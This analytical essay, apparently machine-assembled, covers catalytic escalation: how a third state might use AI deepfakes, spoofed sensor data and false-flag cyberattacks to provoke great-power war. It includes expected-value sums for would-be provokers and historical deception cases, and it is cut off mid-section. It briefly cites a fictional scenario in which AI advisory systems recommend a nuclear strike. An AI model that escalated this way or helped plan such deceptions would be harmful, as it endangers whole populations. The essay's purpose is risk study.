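# Catalytic Escalation: How a Third State Could Use AI-Enabled Deception to Set Great Powers Against Each Other

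## What catalytic war means and where the idea came from

Catalytic war is a war between two powers that a third party deliberately starts for its own reasons. The name comes from chemistry, where a catalyst sets off a reaction between other substances without being changed itself. During the Cold War, people feared that a small or new nuclear state would provoke a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. No catalytic nuclear war has ever happened.

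In a simple case, State C damages a computer network in State A and leaves evidence that points to State B. State A hits back at State B. State B is innocent, so it sees an unprovoked attack and retaliates. Herbert Lin's *Escalation Dynamics and Conflict Termination in Cyberspace*, a 2012 article on how computer conflicts grow, uses almost this sequence to define catalytic escalation. That term is broader than catalytic war because it covers any case in which a third party's act starts or worsens a crisis between two powers, whether or not war follows. In the example, State C is the provoker, and States A and B are the target powers.

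### Kahn's account and his doubts

The nuclear strategist Herman Kahn discussed the idea in an essay for Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), a special issue of the journal of the American Academy of Arts and Sciences. Kahn listed five ways in which a nuclear war could begin: by accident; through a game of chicken in which neither side swerves; by calculation, when a government decides that fighting is its least bad choice; by escalation out of a smaller crisis; and by catalysis. The order was roughly his own estimate of their probability, so catalytic war came last, and it came last on a list of things he already thought unlikely. He put accidental war first only because the other four seemed less probable still, and he said it would be hard to convince him that the chance of an accidental war was above one in ten a year. (He added that even one in a hundred would be unsatisfactory.)

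In the version usually discussed, a power ranked third, fourth or fifth gets the top two to destroy each other, and so moves up two places. Such a power is an extreme case of what scholars now call a revisionist state, one that wants to change the existing distribution of power, territory or rules. Kahn noted that this prospect was one of the main reasons some people feared the spread of nuclear weapons.

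Kahn did not find the idea plausible, for two reasons. He thought the risk to the triggering power was so great that it was hard to imagine a government deciding to do it and following through. More importantly, in his view, the United States and the Soviet Union would probably build slow-reacting forces "with a lot of stops in them" before the decision for all-out war, and a third party would have to get its deception past every stop. He allowed that a provoker that tried hard enough, and had a large enough capability, might still succeed.

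The first objection concerns a provoker's motives and risks, and the second concerns how governments and their forces respond to warnings of attack. Either objection could be wrong while the other holds. A state might accept the risk of provoking a war but fail because both target powers are cautious. It is also possible that the target powers would be easy to provoke but no state would want to try.

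Kahn's own pages on accidental war describe the checks on escalation and how they could fail. A commander with an ambiguous radar warning could take precautions but had to wait for confirmation before doing anything irrevocable. Those precautions might remove some of the ordinary safeguards on the force, and the other side might mistake them for preparations to attack. It would then take precautions of its own, which would seem to confirm the original alarm. Kahn also imagined an American submarine firing missiles at the United States by mistake. Washington would know that Moscow was innocent but might still feel pressure to strike, because it could not be sure that Moscow would believe Washington knew this and hold its fire. Knowing who was responsible therefore does not always end the danger, because each side also has to know that the other knows. Kahn concluded that the two sides needed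 better ways to communicate and to make it safe to wait, and US–Soviet agreements of 1971 and 1973 later partly met those needs.

Kahn took a second kind of catalytic war much more seriously, in which a desperate third nation thinks that only a war between others can solve its problem. He imagined India losing a war against China and concluding that an American strike on China and Russia would rescue it. Any method of bringing about that strike would then seem as good to India as any other. In his other example, China, hard pressed over Taiwan, told the Soviet Union that it would attack the United States the next day and that the Soviets might as well join in, since the Americans would hit them regardless. Kahn admitted that both stories sounded somewhat implausible as he told them. But they weaken his first objection, because a government that expects to lose everything has less to fear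 from being found out.

The two examples also differ in their use of deception, though Kahn did not dwell on this. India would have to mislead Washington, or at least manoeuvre it, whereas China openly presents its ally with an accomplished fact. Kahn also suggested a still broader definition that counts any use of military or diplomatic power to embroil larger nations. Under that definition, the First World War was a catalytic war set off by Serbia and Austria. This is too broad to be much use for studying deception, because Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia openly and the larger powers came in through alliances and mobilization plans that everyone knew about. Lin's definition, in which a third party provokes two others into conflict, is closer to what most people mean by the term.

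Two years after Kahn's essay, the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* published an article devoted to the idea, Donald Kobe's *A theory of catalytic war* (1962).

### Neighbouring ideas

Several other routes to war look similar from the outside, and writers on nuclear risk do not always keep them apart.

Nobody sets out to cause an accidental war. In 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five American missile launches that had not taken place. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, put the odds of a real attack at about even and told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, as *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019) recounts in its survey of automation in nuclear forces. A provoker could try to create the same false warning deliberately. The practical difference is that faults occur at random, mostly when tensions are low, whereas a provoker can wait until the target powers already expect the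 worst of each other.

Inadvertent escalation starts with a deliberate act that one side does not expect the other to see as escalatory. In Lin's illustration, one nation does something it regards as a mild show of displeasure, and the other takes it for a major attack and responds on that scale. *AI, Autonomy, and the Risk of Nuclear War* (2022), by the strategic studies scholar James Johnson, gives a fictional example with no third-party provoker. A Taiwanese patrol boat collides with an uncrewed Chinese vessel. Deepfakes and false-flag operations inflame the crisis, but the push to war comes from two AI advisory systems, one American and one Chinese, each of which interprets the other side's reactions as preparation for an attack. Eighty-five minutes after the collision, the American system recommends a limited nuclear strike.

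An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on national security, groups accidental, inadvertent and catalytic escalation together as "unintentional". The term fits the target powers, neither of which wanted the war, but the provoker did want it. Better engineering can reduce accidents and clearer signals can reduce inadvertent escalation, but a provoker will look for ways around both.

Proxy war is the easiest to confuse with catalytic war, since in each case a smaller party can pull in larger ones. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, break this route into a chain of four terms:

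risk of great-power war = rate of smaller wars × chance that great powers join on opposite sides × chance that their involvement escalates × (1 − chance of de-escalation)

They note that the chain never ran to its end during the Cold War and credit difficult crisis management that sometimes barely succeeded, helped by direct communication and by having hours to make decisions. Throughout such a crisis, the great powers know which client they are backing and who is on the other side, but a catalytic provoker hides its role. It can also skip the formula's first two steps, a smaller war and gradual involvement, because it needs only an incident that seems to come from the other great power. The last two steps still apply in full.

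In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), John Mearsheimer uses "bait and bleed" for a strategy of drawing rivals into a long war of attrition with each other while the baiter stays out and keeps its strength. His example is Catherine the Great, who told her secretary in 1791 that she wanted to push Vienna and Berlin into French affairs to have her own hands free. Kahn's ambitious third nation does much the same thing with higher stakes. But a baiter can use ordinary diplomacy, with no deception about who did what, and it wants a long war. A desperate provoker may want a very short one, or only a crisis that relieves the pressure on it. Mearsheimer uses a separate term, "bloodletting", for prolonging a war that the rivals began on their own.

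The political scientist Vipin Narang uses the word "catalytic" in another sense. In a catalytic nuclear posture, a small nuclear state tries to get its patron to intervene on its behalf by threatening that a crisis might turn nuclear. The patron has to know which state is asking for protection, whereas a provoker in a catalytic war would usually prefer that nobody knew it was involved.

### The terms of deception

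A provoker has two broad ways to mislead a government. It can carry out a real attack and have someone else take the blame, or it can fabricate evidence of an attack that never happened or a plan that does not exist.

A false-flag operation is an act designed to look like the work of someone else. If the victim is deceived, the result is misidentification, in which the victim blames the wrong party for a real attack. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, video or imagery of something that did not happen. Spoofing means feeding a receiver or sensor a false signal that it processes as real, so that a radar, for instance, shows an aircraft where there is none.

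Attribution means establishing who is responsible for an act, and with what confidence. Lin separates technical attribution, which relies on clues left by a computer intrusion, from all-source attribution, which adds everything else a government knows, including intelligence from spies and intercepts. All-source attribution produces a judgment that seldom amounts to proof. Lin considers attribution less hopeless than people often claim, but lists the need for a rapid response as one factor that makes mistakes more likely.

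That need is greatest under launch on warning, a posture that allows a state to fire its nuclear weapons when sensors indicate an attack, before any warhead lands. This is nearly the opposite of Kahn's slow forces with many stops. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus*, a 2025 paper from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), calls the posture destabilizing and warns that fear of falling behind in military AI could push a state towards it.

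### Johnson's revival of the idea

For most of its history, the idea of catalytic war depended on the provoker having a nuclear weapon, or at least some way to cause a nuclear explosion. This made such a war seem unlikely, and it made the provoker easy to catch. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, a 2025 paper on defence planning, notes that launch-detection satellites and nuclear forensics leave a nuclear attacker little hope of staying anonymous. It suggests that AI might change this, citing sophisticated cyberattacks as one example.

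*'Catalytic nuclear war' in the age of artificial intelligence & autonomy* (Johnson, 2021) built a full argument on that change. Lin had already suggested that the anonymity of computer operations might make false flags easier than they are with physical weapons. Johnson went further, claiming that a third party could now manipulate information as a more accessible alternative to getting a nuclear weapon or building a crude radioactive one. The third party would need to change what the people in charge of nuclear warheads believed, but would not need access to the warheads themselves.

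Johnson's summary of the article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point, starts with a 2016 incident in which a website called AWD News falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack if it interfered in Syria. Pakistan's defence minister, Khawaja Muhammad Asif, reminded Israel on Twitter that Pakistan was a nuclear power too, and the Israeli defence ministry then called the report fictitious. The case is good evidence that a senior official can react publicly to a crude fake before anyone has checked it. It is much weaker evidence about war, because a tweet is easy to send and commits nobody to anything, and a single denial was enough to expose the story.

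The argument has three strands. First, modern command systems collect so much data that officers may struggle to judge which of it is sound. Second, automation brings automation bias, the habit of trusting a machine's output more than it deserves. Third, AI makes disinformation cheaper and more convincing. Johnson thinks these problems reinforce one another and do the most harm in a crisis, when leaders are tired, short of time, inclined to quick intuitive judgments and ready to see what they expect. If the false information suggests that an attack is about to begin, striking first may look like the safest choice.

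Three fictional scenarios show how this might go.

In the first, a non-state group launches a false-flag cyber operation against two rival states, and each blames the other. One concludes that an attack is coming and strikes first, which its rival sees as unprovoked aggression.

In the second, during a period of tension, a third party fills social media and open-source mapping platforms with false satellite images and location data that seem to show one state moving its mobile nuclear launchers. The rival state cannot tell whether the material is genuine, but its military presses for action, and it launches what it believes is a pre-emptive strike.

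In the third, the provoker is a state. It hires hackers to release a deepfake of another country's commanders planning a first strike, and the video reaches the intended victim's AI-assisted intelligence system. The victim attacks the country whose commanders appeared in the fake. That country, fearing the loss of its leadership and its chance to strike first, escalates at once.

These scenarios are illustrations, and they share the same gap. The deception is easy to believe, but the scenarios also assume, without much argument, that a nuclear-armed government would go from a false belief to a military strike with nothing in between to stop it. Kahn doubted this step. Johnson gives the second scenario some alternative endings, in which detection software exposes the fake or the accused state reassures its rival through a private channel. Nothing in the scenario makes those endings less likely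 than the violent one.

The first of the three scenarios contains the most original idea, which Johnson calls a "double-sided catalytic attack". In Lin's version, only State A suffers the first blow, so State B can truthfully say that it has done nothing and has no quarrel. In a double-sided attack, the provoker hits both states and makes each believe that the other is responsible. Each government then hears denials from a country that it believes has just attacked it, and any precautions the other takes look like the next move in a campaign.

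A double-sided attack also has a weakness, because the provoker must run two operations without a mistake and investigators have twice as much to find. If the target powers talk, they may notice that each has suffered an attack it cannot explain and that neither admits to, which would strongly suggest that someone else is involved. The method therefore depends even more than the ordinary kind on the two governments not sharing what they know in time.

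In much of Johnson's account the provoker is a non-state actor, sometimes one with an apocalyptic outlook. Such a group has no cities or territory to threaten, so Kahn's point about the risk to the triggering power hardly applies to it. But it is also the actor least likely to succeed. Johnson concedes that less sophisticated groups probably couldn't attack early-warning systems, but expects AI to make such attacks easier. A state may have the intelligence services, technical skill and knowledge of both target powers that Kahn's "large enough capability" implies, but it also has a great deal to lose if either power discovers what it did.

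## Which states might gain from such a war, and what they would risk

Kahn's first objection, in his Daedalus essay, was that starting a catalytic war would be too dangerous for the state that tried it. Whether he was right depends on what that state hopes to gain and how much it has left to lose. Written as a sum, a provoker has reason to act if:

chance of success × gain > chance of exposure × punishment + expected damage from the war

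The last term is the harm the war would do to the provoker, multiplied by the chance that the war happens. Nobody knows the true values for any state, so the numbers that follow are invented only to show how much each part of the sum matters.

This example assumes for now that war damage is zero. An ambitious state thinks it has a 2% chance of setting the target powers against each other, and it values that result at 100. It also expects a 50% chance of being exposed and punished, and it rates the harm from that punishment at 20. Its expected gain is 2 and its expected harm is 10, so it should drop the idea. A second state is already facing ruin and has so little left to lose that it rates the harm from the same punishment at only 2. Its expected gain is still 2, but its expected harm is 1, so it expects a net gain despite the same poor odds of success.

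Adding war damage can reverse the second result. A real state could lose trade and might suffer fallout, although the chemical metaphor, as Johnson noted for the Modern War Institute, implies that the third party comes through unscathed. If the war would do 60 in damage to either state, a 2% chance of war adds 1.2 to each state's expected losses. The desperate state's losses rise from 1 to 2.2, which exceeds its expected gain of 2, and the ambitious state's rise from 10 to 11.2. Any state that would lose more from the war than it gained should not try to start one, even if it were certain that it would never be caught.

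However, a government close to ruin may discount war damage as it discounts punishment. If the figure for war damage shrinks from 60 to 6, the government's total loss falls to 1.12 and the gamble looks attractive again. A leader who expects to lose power, and perhaps to die, may also give very little weight to harm to the rest of the country.

The calculation oversimplifies by treating success and exposure as separate events. Exposure before anyone retaliates would probably prevent the war, while a large enough war might leave nobody able to punish the provoker.

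### Wanting a crisis without a war

A provoker could get much of what it might want from a catalytic war with less risk by causing a tense standoff, which can tie down a great power's forces or set it quarrelling with its allies without any fighting.

Suppose a provoker has a 30% chance of causing a crisis worth 15 to it, for an expected gain of 4.5. The chance of exposure is still 50%, but the punishment is milder, say 5, for an expected loss of 2.5. There is also a 2% chance that the crisis grows into a war in which the provoker would lose 60, which adds 1.2. The total expected loss is 3.7, so the provoker comes out ahead on average. If the chance of war is really 4%, the expected loss rises to 4.9, which is more than the expected gain.

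The outcome for the provoker depends on how likely the crisis is to become a war, which it can only guess because the target powers decide how far to escalate. A government that would never choose to start a great-power war might still cause one by overestimating its ability to keep a crisis small, and this may be a more realistic danger than a deliberate attempt to start one.

### Russia and a US–China crisis

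The closest thing to a documented motive comes from Russia. In February 2023 Vladimir Zharikhin, deputy head of an institute with close ties to Russia's security apparatus, sent the Foreign Ministry a policy proposal. He suggested stirring up a US–China conflict over Taiwan to push China closer to Russia, and raising tensions around Israel, Iran and Syria to distract the United States. The Washington Post's *Secret Russian foreign policy document urges action to weaken the U.S.* described the proposal in 2024, along with a classified ministry paper from April 2023 that called for an "offensive information campaign" against unfriendly states.

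This is evidence that someone with access to the ministry put the idea in writing, but not that the ministry adopted it. The ministry had asked academics for suggestions, and the Post reported no decision to act on this one. The stated aims, closer ties with Beijing and a distracted Washington, were also limited.

Rumer (2024), in *Taiwan and the Limits of the Russia-China Friendship*, argues that Russia benefits from tension in the Asia-Pacific because it draws American attention away from Europe, but that a US–China war over Taiwan would most likely be against Russian interests. Such a war could become a global catastrophe, endanger Russia's military and economic assets on the Pacific coast, and disrupt the world economy. Korostikov (2025), in *A Protracted U.S.-China Trade War Would Be a Gift to Moscow*, points out that a long US–China trade war would also help Russia, since it could take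 over some of the lost trade.

Russia depends so heavily on China that it would suffer if a war damaged the Chinese economy or if Beijing punished it for trying to start one. China takes roughly 30% of Russia's exports and supplies 57% of its imports, according to *Limits to the No-Limits Partnership* (Hamilton and Stent, 2026), a study of how Russian leaders see the relationship. It also provides 90% of the technology that Russia imports despite sanctions. A US–China war would put those supplies at risk. If Beijing instead discovered that Moscow had tried to trick it into such a war, Russia could lose the one partner that can keep it fighting in Ukraine. There is distrust between the two countries, and a leaked document from the FSB, Russia's security service, calls China "the enemy", but that is a poor reason to attack a supplier Russia cannot replace.

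The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, showed how much Russia can gain when the United States is occupied with a conflict elsewhere. Graham's *The Iran War Is a Boon for Russia. Putin Should Still Worry* recounts that Russian oil revenue doubled in the first three weeks because Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz and Washington temporarily eased its restrictions on Russian oil. The fighting also used up air-defence munitions that might have gone to Ukraine. Chatham House's *The Iran war has been an economic gift for Putin* (2026) cites a Reuters calculation that revenue from Russia's largest oil tax would double to $9 billion in April.

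The war also had drawbacks for Russia, which Graham notes looked unable to protect its partners and had no real part in the diplomacy to end the fighting. An analysis from Harvard's Belfer Center suggests that Russia may have shared intelligence with Iran partly to keep the Americans occupied there, but that is an inference about motive. The war is not a good model for Taiwan. Russia profited because Iranian and Gulf oil left the market while China went on buying, and a US–China war could cut off China's purchases.

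The evidence that Moscow wants to divide its opponents is stronger than any evidence that it wants a Pacific war. The Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service (2026) reports that Russia offers Washington economic cooperation partly to widen what Moscow sees as rifts between the United States and Europe. The service works for a NATO government with reason to fear Russia, but its account fits the pattern of limited aims. Open offers of business also carry almost none of the risk of a false-flag operation.

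### China and a NATO–Russia crisis

In July 2025 China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, reportedly told the European Union's top diplomat, Kaja Kallas, that Beijing could not accept a Russian defeat in Ukraine, because the United States might then turn its full attention to China. The account comes from an unnamed official briefed on the talks, cited in Paton Walsh's CNN report *China tells EU it can't accept Russia losing its war against Ukraine*. The official took Wang's remarks to mean that China might prefer a long war. Asked about the exchange, a Chinese spokeswoman said that a prolonged crisis served nobody's interests.

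If the report is accurate, Wang had a motive for keeping an existing war going. That motive would not extend to widening the war to NATO, because Russia might lose the wider war, and Wang reportedly said China could not accept a Russian defeat. Hamilton and Stent conclude that China gives Russia enough support to avoid defeat but not enough to win decisively, and that China does not want to be drawn into a broader campaign against the European order. They also say Beijing opposes Russian nuclear threats.

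China would also risk its trade with Europe. According to RSIS (2025), a Singapore school of international studies, China's trade with the European Union was worth $785.8 billion in 2024. Its trade with Russia in 2025 was worth $234 billion, less than a third as much. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence institute, lists the loss of the European market first among China's reasons for wanting to avoid a Russia–NATO war. China is far from desperate. Of the four states considered here, it has the most to lose from exposure and probably the least need to take the risk.

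In 2025, Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, predicted that Xi Jinping, before attacking Taiwan, would ask Vladimir Putin to keep NATO busy by attacking its territory, according to The Independent. This was speculation, and even if it came true, it would not be catalytic war in the usual sense. Putin would know who was asking and why, so China would be recruiting a partner for its own war rather than tricking Russia into fighting.

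### Iran after the 2026 war

Iran is now the closest of the four to Kahn's desperate state. American and Israeli strikes killed many of its senior leaders and damaged its energy infrastructure. On July 13, 2026, after a deal to stop the fighting broke down, the United States reimposed a blockade on Iranian ports and shipping. Oil sales are Tehran's main source of hard currency, and *Iranian oil offers to Chinese buyers fall as US blockade bites* (Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that shipments fell and prices jumped. The threat of further punishment is somewhat less likely to deter a government in this position, and Tehran would benefit greatly from a crisis that drew American ships away from the Gulf.

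But Iran also depends on China to buy its oil. During a month-long pause in the blockade, it rushed 70 million barrels, worth up to $6 billion, towards China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran shipped 70 million barrels of oil during US truce*. By late August, China's imports of Iranian oil had nearly halved since the start of the war (Gnana, 2026, *China's Iranian oil imports nearly halve since war*). In November, International Business Times' *Iran Reportedly Buying Oil Facilities in China to Bypass U.S. Sanctions* (2026) described negotiations for terminals that would serve as a hub for the sanctioned trade. A US–China war would probably stop that trade altogether.

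A NATO–Russia crisis would therefore suit Iran better, since it could distract Washington and leave the Chinese market intact. It would still hurt Iran, because Russia, which has reportedly been sending it advanced drones, would need its weapons at home.

All of this reasoning rests on Iran's circumstances, with no Iranian counterpart to Zharikhin's paper to support it. Under pressure, Iran reportedly made open threats against Gulf states and shipping in the Strait of Hormuz to make the war more damaging for America's partners. Lieberman's *Deterrence and Triangular Coercion* treats this strategy as coercion through third parties. These threats suggest that a desperate state may have quicker and more reliable options than deceiving two great powers, but they are weak evidence about what Iran might try in secret.

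### North Korea and its two patrons

North Korea seems less likely to act out of desperation now than it did a few years ago. It has since sent Russia large quantities of arms as well as troops, about 16,000 of whom remain in the Kursk region. In return, it appears to be gaining advanced technology and a lasting place in Russia's defence supply chains (Lim and Lee, 2026, *All the Way With Moscow?*). The two countries' 2024 treaty promises military assistance if either is attacked, though *Strategic Opportunism*, from the Polish research institute PISM, notes that the help is not automatic.

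The alliance has also made China more attentive to North Korea. Xi paid a state visit to Pyongyang in June 2026, which Scobell's *Xi visits Pyongyang and China rehabilitates North Korea* attributes partly to Russia's renewed standing in the region. Two great powers now compete for North Korea's friendship, and a war involving either one could end that competition.

Kim Jong Un might welcome a US–China clash because it would leave the United States with fewer forces to spare for Korea. But the fighting would be close to North Korea, with American allies on either side of it. China also accounted for about 98% of North Korea's recorded foreign trade in 2024 (Mita, Watanabe and Walker, 2026, *North Korea strengthens its geopolitical position through China and Russia*), and could restrict that trade if it discovered the deception. Russia could soften the punishment, so North Korea has somewhat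 less to fear from exposure than it once did, but Russia could hardly replace that trade quickly.

A NATO–Russia war would make Moscow willing to pay North Korea more for shells and soldiers. It would also endanger North Korean troops and might bring down Russia, the patron that supplies Pyongyang with technology. North Korea gains more from a long war confined to Ukraine. The Stimson Center has noted how closely North Korea's Foreign Ministry follows US–China competition, but most governments in the region do the same, so this attention doesn't show that Pyongyang plans to inflame the rivalry.

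### The threatened ally

A state about to lose its place in the world order may have more reason to provoke a war than one that wants to change that order. Kahn's examples of desperate provokers, India and China, were hard-pressed states that wanted a great power to fight on their side. In the crises considered here, Taiwan and Ukraine are in a comparable position, since each relies on Western support against a much larger neighbour. This comparison concerns only their incentives, not what either government has planned.

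The invented numbers help show why the objection is serious. A client has a better chance of success, perhaps 10%, because its patron already distrusts the other power and may already be considering intervention. If survival is worth 100, the expected gain is 10. The client most fears losing its patron's support. If that loss counts as 20 and the chance of exposure is 50%, the expected loss is also 10, so the client only breaks even before counting any damage from a wider war.

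Now suppose the client is sure that its patron will stay out and that it will be defeated. It has little support left to lose, so the loss from forfeiting that support falls to 2 and the expected punishment to 1. Even if a wider war would do the client another 60 in harm, a 10% chance of one adds only 6, for a total expected loss of 7 against a gain of 10. The incentive is therefore greatest when a patron appears to be abandoning its client. A credible promise of help would reduce the incentive, but it would also make the patron more likely to end up in the war.

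Patrons can see this motive too, and they have good reason to check alarming evidence from a client. A client can also ask for help openly, or issue the kind of nuclear threat that Narang describes, without risking the relationship by lying.

A client can also be a revisionist state. North Korea is both, and Long notes in *Beyond Denuclearization* that its treaty with Beijing is China's only defence treaty. If Kim believed that an American attack was about to end his rule, he would have the desperate client's reasons for drawing China in. A smaller ally's actions have led to a clash of this kind before. When North Korea invaded the South in 1950, Washington had no doubt about who had attacked, and it intervened because it saw the invasion as Soviet-backed expansion, as Ellis (2026) recounts in *The United States and the Causes of War*. By the end of that year, American and Chinese troops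 were fighting each other.

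## Earlier attempts to draw other states into conflict by deception

Unlike North Korea, which attacked openly in 1950, some governments have tried to turn other states against each other by deception. Five cases have enough evidence to compare. None is a perfect example of catalytic escalation. Historians still dispute who was behind some of them and what the perpetrators wanted, and in one case the suspected deceiver openly joined the quarrel.

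### The map of a Nazi South America, 1941

In 1941, Britain was threatened by Germany and needed a stronger ally, so it wanted the United States to join the war. But no declaration of war could have passed Congress, according to Time's *Map of the Crisis*, written that November. On October 27, in his *Address for Navy and Total Defense Day* (1941), President Franklin Roosevelt said he had a secret map made by Hitler's government. It showed fourteen Latin American countries reorganized into five vassal states, one of which included the Panama Canal.

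The map was probably a British forgery. According to the cover story, a British agent had taken it from a German courier after a car crash in Buenos Aires. Ivar Bryce, who worked for British intelligence, wrote in a 1975 memoir that he had sketched trial maps on his blotter and found one of them very convincing. American Heritage's *Big Leak* treats British authorship as settled, while Big Think's *A Map of Nazi South America (Forged by the British)* considers it probable but not provable.

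It is hard to say whether Roosevelt believed the map was genuine. He already favoured doing more against Germany, so he had reason to use it even if he had doubts. Five days later, Germany formally denied that any such map existed. The denial was probably true, but Hitler's government had given Americans little reason to believe it.

The effect on American policy seems to have been small. The navy had been under orders since September to shoot at German vessels on sight, and a German torpedo had killed eleven American sailors ten days before the speech. The House of Representatives had already voted to loosen the Neutrality Act. The United States entered the war only after Japan attacked Pearl Harbor on December 7. Bryce's account appeared 34 years after the speech.

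### Israel's sabotage operation in Egypt, 1954

In the summer of 1954 Britain was negotiating the withdrawal of its 80,000 troops from Egypt, a withdrawal Israel saw as a danger. Israeli military intelligence recruited a group of Egyptian Jews to plant bombs in cinemas, libraries and American educational centres. The Israeli Ministry of Defense's *The Lavon affair* calls this a false-flag operation whose intended scapegoats included the Muslim Brotherhood and Egyptian Communists. Moshe Dayan, the army's chief of staff, told his generals afterwards that the aim had been to delay the withdrawal by creating tension between the Egyptians and the British. Ginsburg's *New revelations in Lavon Affair raise more questions than they answer* reports that Dayan had opposed the plan, citing documents the army's archives released in 2015.

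This case fits the definition of catalytic escalation better than most, since Israel was a hidden third party and wanted a quarrel between two other states. But there is no sign that Britain was ever deceived, and it went ahead with its withdrawal. The first attack, on July 2, set fire to a post office in Alexandria. On July 23, when the group had five more attacks planned, a device caught fire in Philip Natanson's pocket outside a cinema, and the police soon arrested nearly the whole cell. Egypt put the prisoners on trial that December, hanged two and imprisoned six others.

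The trial made the accusation against Israel public within five months. In February 1955 the Israeli public learned of their country's part from a cryptic poem by Natan Alterman, which the military censor let through. Nobody has established who gave the order. Colonel Benjamin Gibli, the head of military intelligence, said the defence minister, Pinhas Lavon, had told him to go ahead. Lavon denied it, and the prime minister, Moshe Sharett, apparently knew nothing. In a transcript of a meeting that December, Gibli seems to give way when Lavon insists they had not spoken until the operation was over. The Jerusalem Post's *Are we any closer to solving the riddle of the Lavon affair* presents this as the closest anyone has come to an answer, but Gibli later blamed Lavon again.

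The confusion matters because Kahn's first objection was that no government would choose to run such a risk, and in this case the government as a whole never made that choice. A colonel or minister acting alone may care more about a narrow military problem than about the harm to the country if the operation were exposed.

The operation's exposure did a good deal of harm. *The Lavon Affair* (Weiss, 2013) traces a chain of events from the trial, through an Israeli raid on Gaza that killed 39 Egyptians, an Egyptian arms deal with the Soviet Union, the loss of Western money for the Aswan Dam, and Egypt's nationalization of the Suez Canal, to the invasion of Egypt by Israel, France and Britain in 1956. Israel had hoped to set Britain against Egypt while staying out of the conflict, but two years later it was fighting Egypt itself. Each step in the chain had other causes as well, so the operation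 probably deserves only part of the blame.

### The false Soviet warning to Egypt, 1967

On May 13, 1967, the Soviet Union warned Egypt that Israel was about to attack Syria, Egypt's ally. Elbahtimy's *Did the Soviet Union Deliberately Instigate the 1967 War* uses Egyptian sources to trace the warning through three channels. Soviet officials told Anwar Sadat, then speaker of the Egyptian parliament, when he stopped in Moscow, and they gave the same information to Egypt's intelligence service and foreign ministry in Cairo. They claimed that about eleven Israeli brigades were massing for the attack. According to The Middle East Journal's *May 1967* (2017), the Soviets expected it between May 17 and 21.

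The brigades were not there. Israel did not reinforce its borders until Egypt had begun its own build-up, according to the CIA's once-secret study *Soviet Policy and the 1967 Arab-Israeli War* (1970). Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, apparently believed the warning, although his own intelligence services had contradictory reports, according to The Washington Times (2007). He had some reason to believe the warning. Israeli aircraft had struck deep inside Syria in April, and on May 12 Israel's prime minister had publicly threatened Syria with severe retaliation for guerrilla raids. Arab critics were also accusing Nasser of being passive and sheltering behind United Nations peacekeepers.

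Egyptian President Gamal Abdel Nasser sent troops into Sinai, told the UN peacekeepers to leave, and on May 22, 1967, closed the Gulf of Aqaba to Israeli ships. Israel attacked on June 5 and won in six days.

Historians still disagree about what Moscow wanted. Ginor (2003) argues in *How The USSR Planned To Destroy Israel in 1967* that the warning was deliberate disinformation. On this account, Soviet leaders wanted Egypt to provoke an Israeli strike so that Soviet forces could intervene against the "aggressor". Ginor cites veterans who described preparations for a naval landing in Israel and bomber crews who received Israeli targets before the war.

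Bar-Noi, in *The Soviet Union And The Six-Day War*, draws the opposite conclusion, based on a secret report that the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, gave to his party's Central Committee on June 20. The report suggests that Moscow suspected an Israeli attack on Syria and hoped that Egyptian troops on Israel's other border would deter it. The closure of the gulf then surprised the Soviets. Elbahtimy's Egyptian minutes support this reading. They record the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, telling the Egyptian defence minister on May 26 that "what you achieved is enough".

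Neither document settles the matter. Brezhnev was explaining a disaster to his own party, and Bar-Noi admits that the report sounds apologetic. Kosygin was speaking after Egypt had closed the gulf, so his caution shows what Moscow wanted by then, not necessarily what it had wanted on May 13. The original warning is better evidence. In the version that American intelligence intercepted, it also advised Egypt to stay calm and not be drawn into fighting, which would be odd advice from a government trying to start a war. Ginor's military evidence depends heavily on memories recorded decades later, and a state can prepare forces to protect a client without having planned the war.

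Miscalculation therefore seems more likely than a plot, but the Soviets may still have lied. The CIA study thought they probably did not believe the report and were using it to prod Nasser into a firmer commitment or to scare Syria into behaving. It also suggested that Israel might have started the rumour in the hope that Moscow would restrain the Syrians. If the CIA was right about Soviet motives, the warning led to inadvertent escalation, whereas Ginor's account would make this close to a catalytic war, except that the Soviets meant to join in.

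The truth came out gradually. Egypt could have learned within days that the troops were not there, but Brezhnev still defended the warning after the war, and the CIA study stayed secret until 2017.

### A fabricated nuclear threat to Pakistan, 2016

Khawaja Asif, Pakistan's defence minister, reminded Israel that his country was also a nuclear power in response to a news story that came from an Iranian influence operation. Johnson's summary for the Modern War Institute leaves out the story's Iranian origin, but that origin makes the case much more relevant, because it means a third party had deceived a minister in one nuclear-armed state about the intentions of another.

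Asif believed the fake article even though it was poorly made. Dawn's *Khawaja Asif reacts to fake news, Israeli defence ministry clarifies position* (2016) notes that the headline attributed the threat to Israel's defence minister, while the first paragraph attributed it to a former minister, Moshe Ya'alon. The supposed reason for the threat was that Pakistan was sending troops to Syria, which it was not. After Israel's denial, Asif posted that Pakistan's nuclear programme was "only a deterrence", according to The National's *Iranian trolling operation blamed for nuclear spat*, and he later deleted his original message.

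Israel exposed the story as false almost immediately, but finding its source took nearly two years. ThinkProgress' *Fake Iranian news site provoked Pakistan's nuclear threat against Israel* reported that in 2018, after Twitter released an archive of suspected Iranian posts, an analyst at the security company FireEye linked the site to a network the company had already found. Asif learned of the Iranian connection only when a reporter contacted him for Reuters' *How Iran spreads disinformation around the world*. Reuters could not determine whether Iran's government was behind the network.

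Nothing suggests that the site's operators were targeting Asif or wanted a nuclear crisis. They published in four languages for about 12,000 visitors a month, and their other causes included Scottish independence. They may have been surprised when a defence minister replied. In *Fake News, Real Consequences*, Meyer warns that a similar mistake during a nuclear standoff could be disastrous. That is plausible, but in a standoff more people would probably check a threat before a minister replied to it.

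### The false quotations from Qatar's emir, 2017

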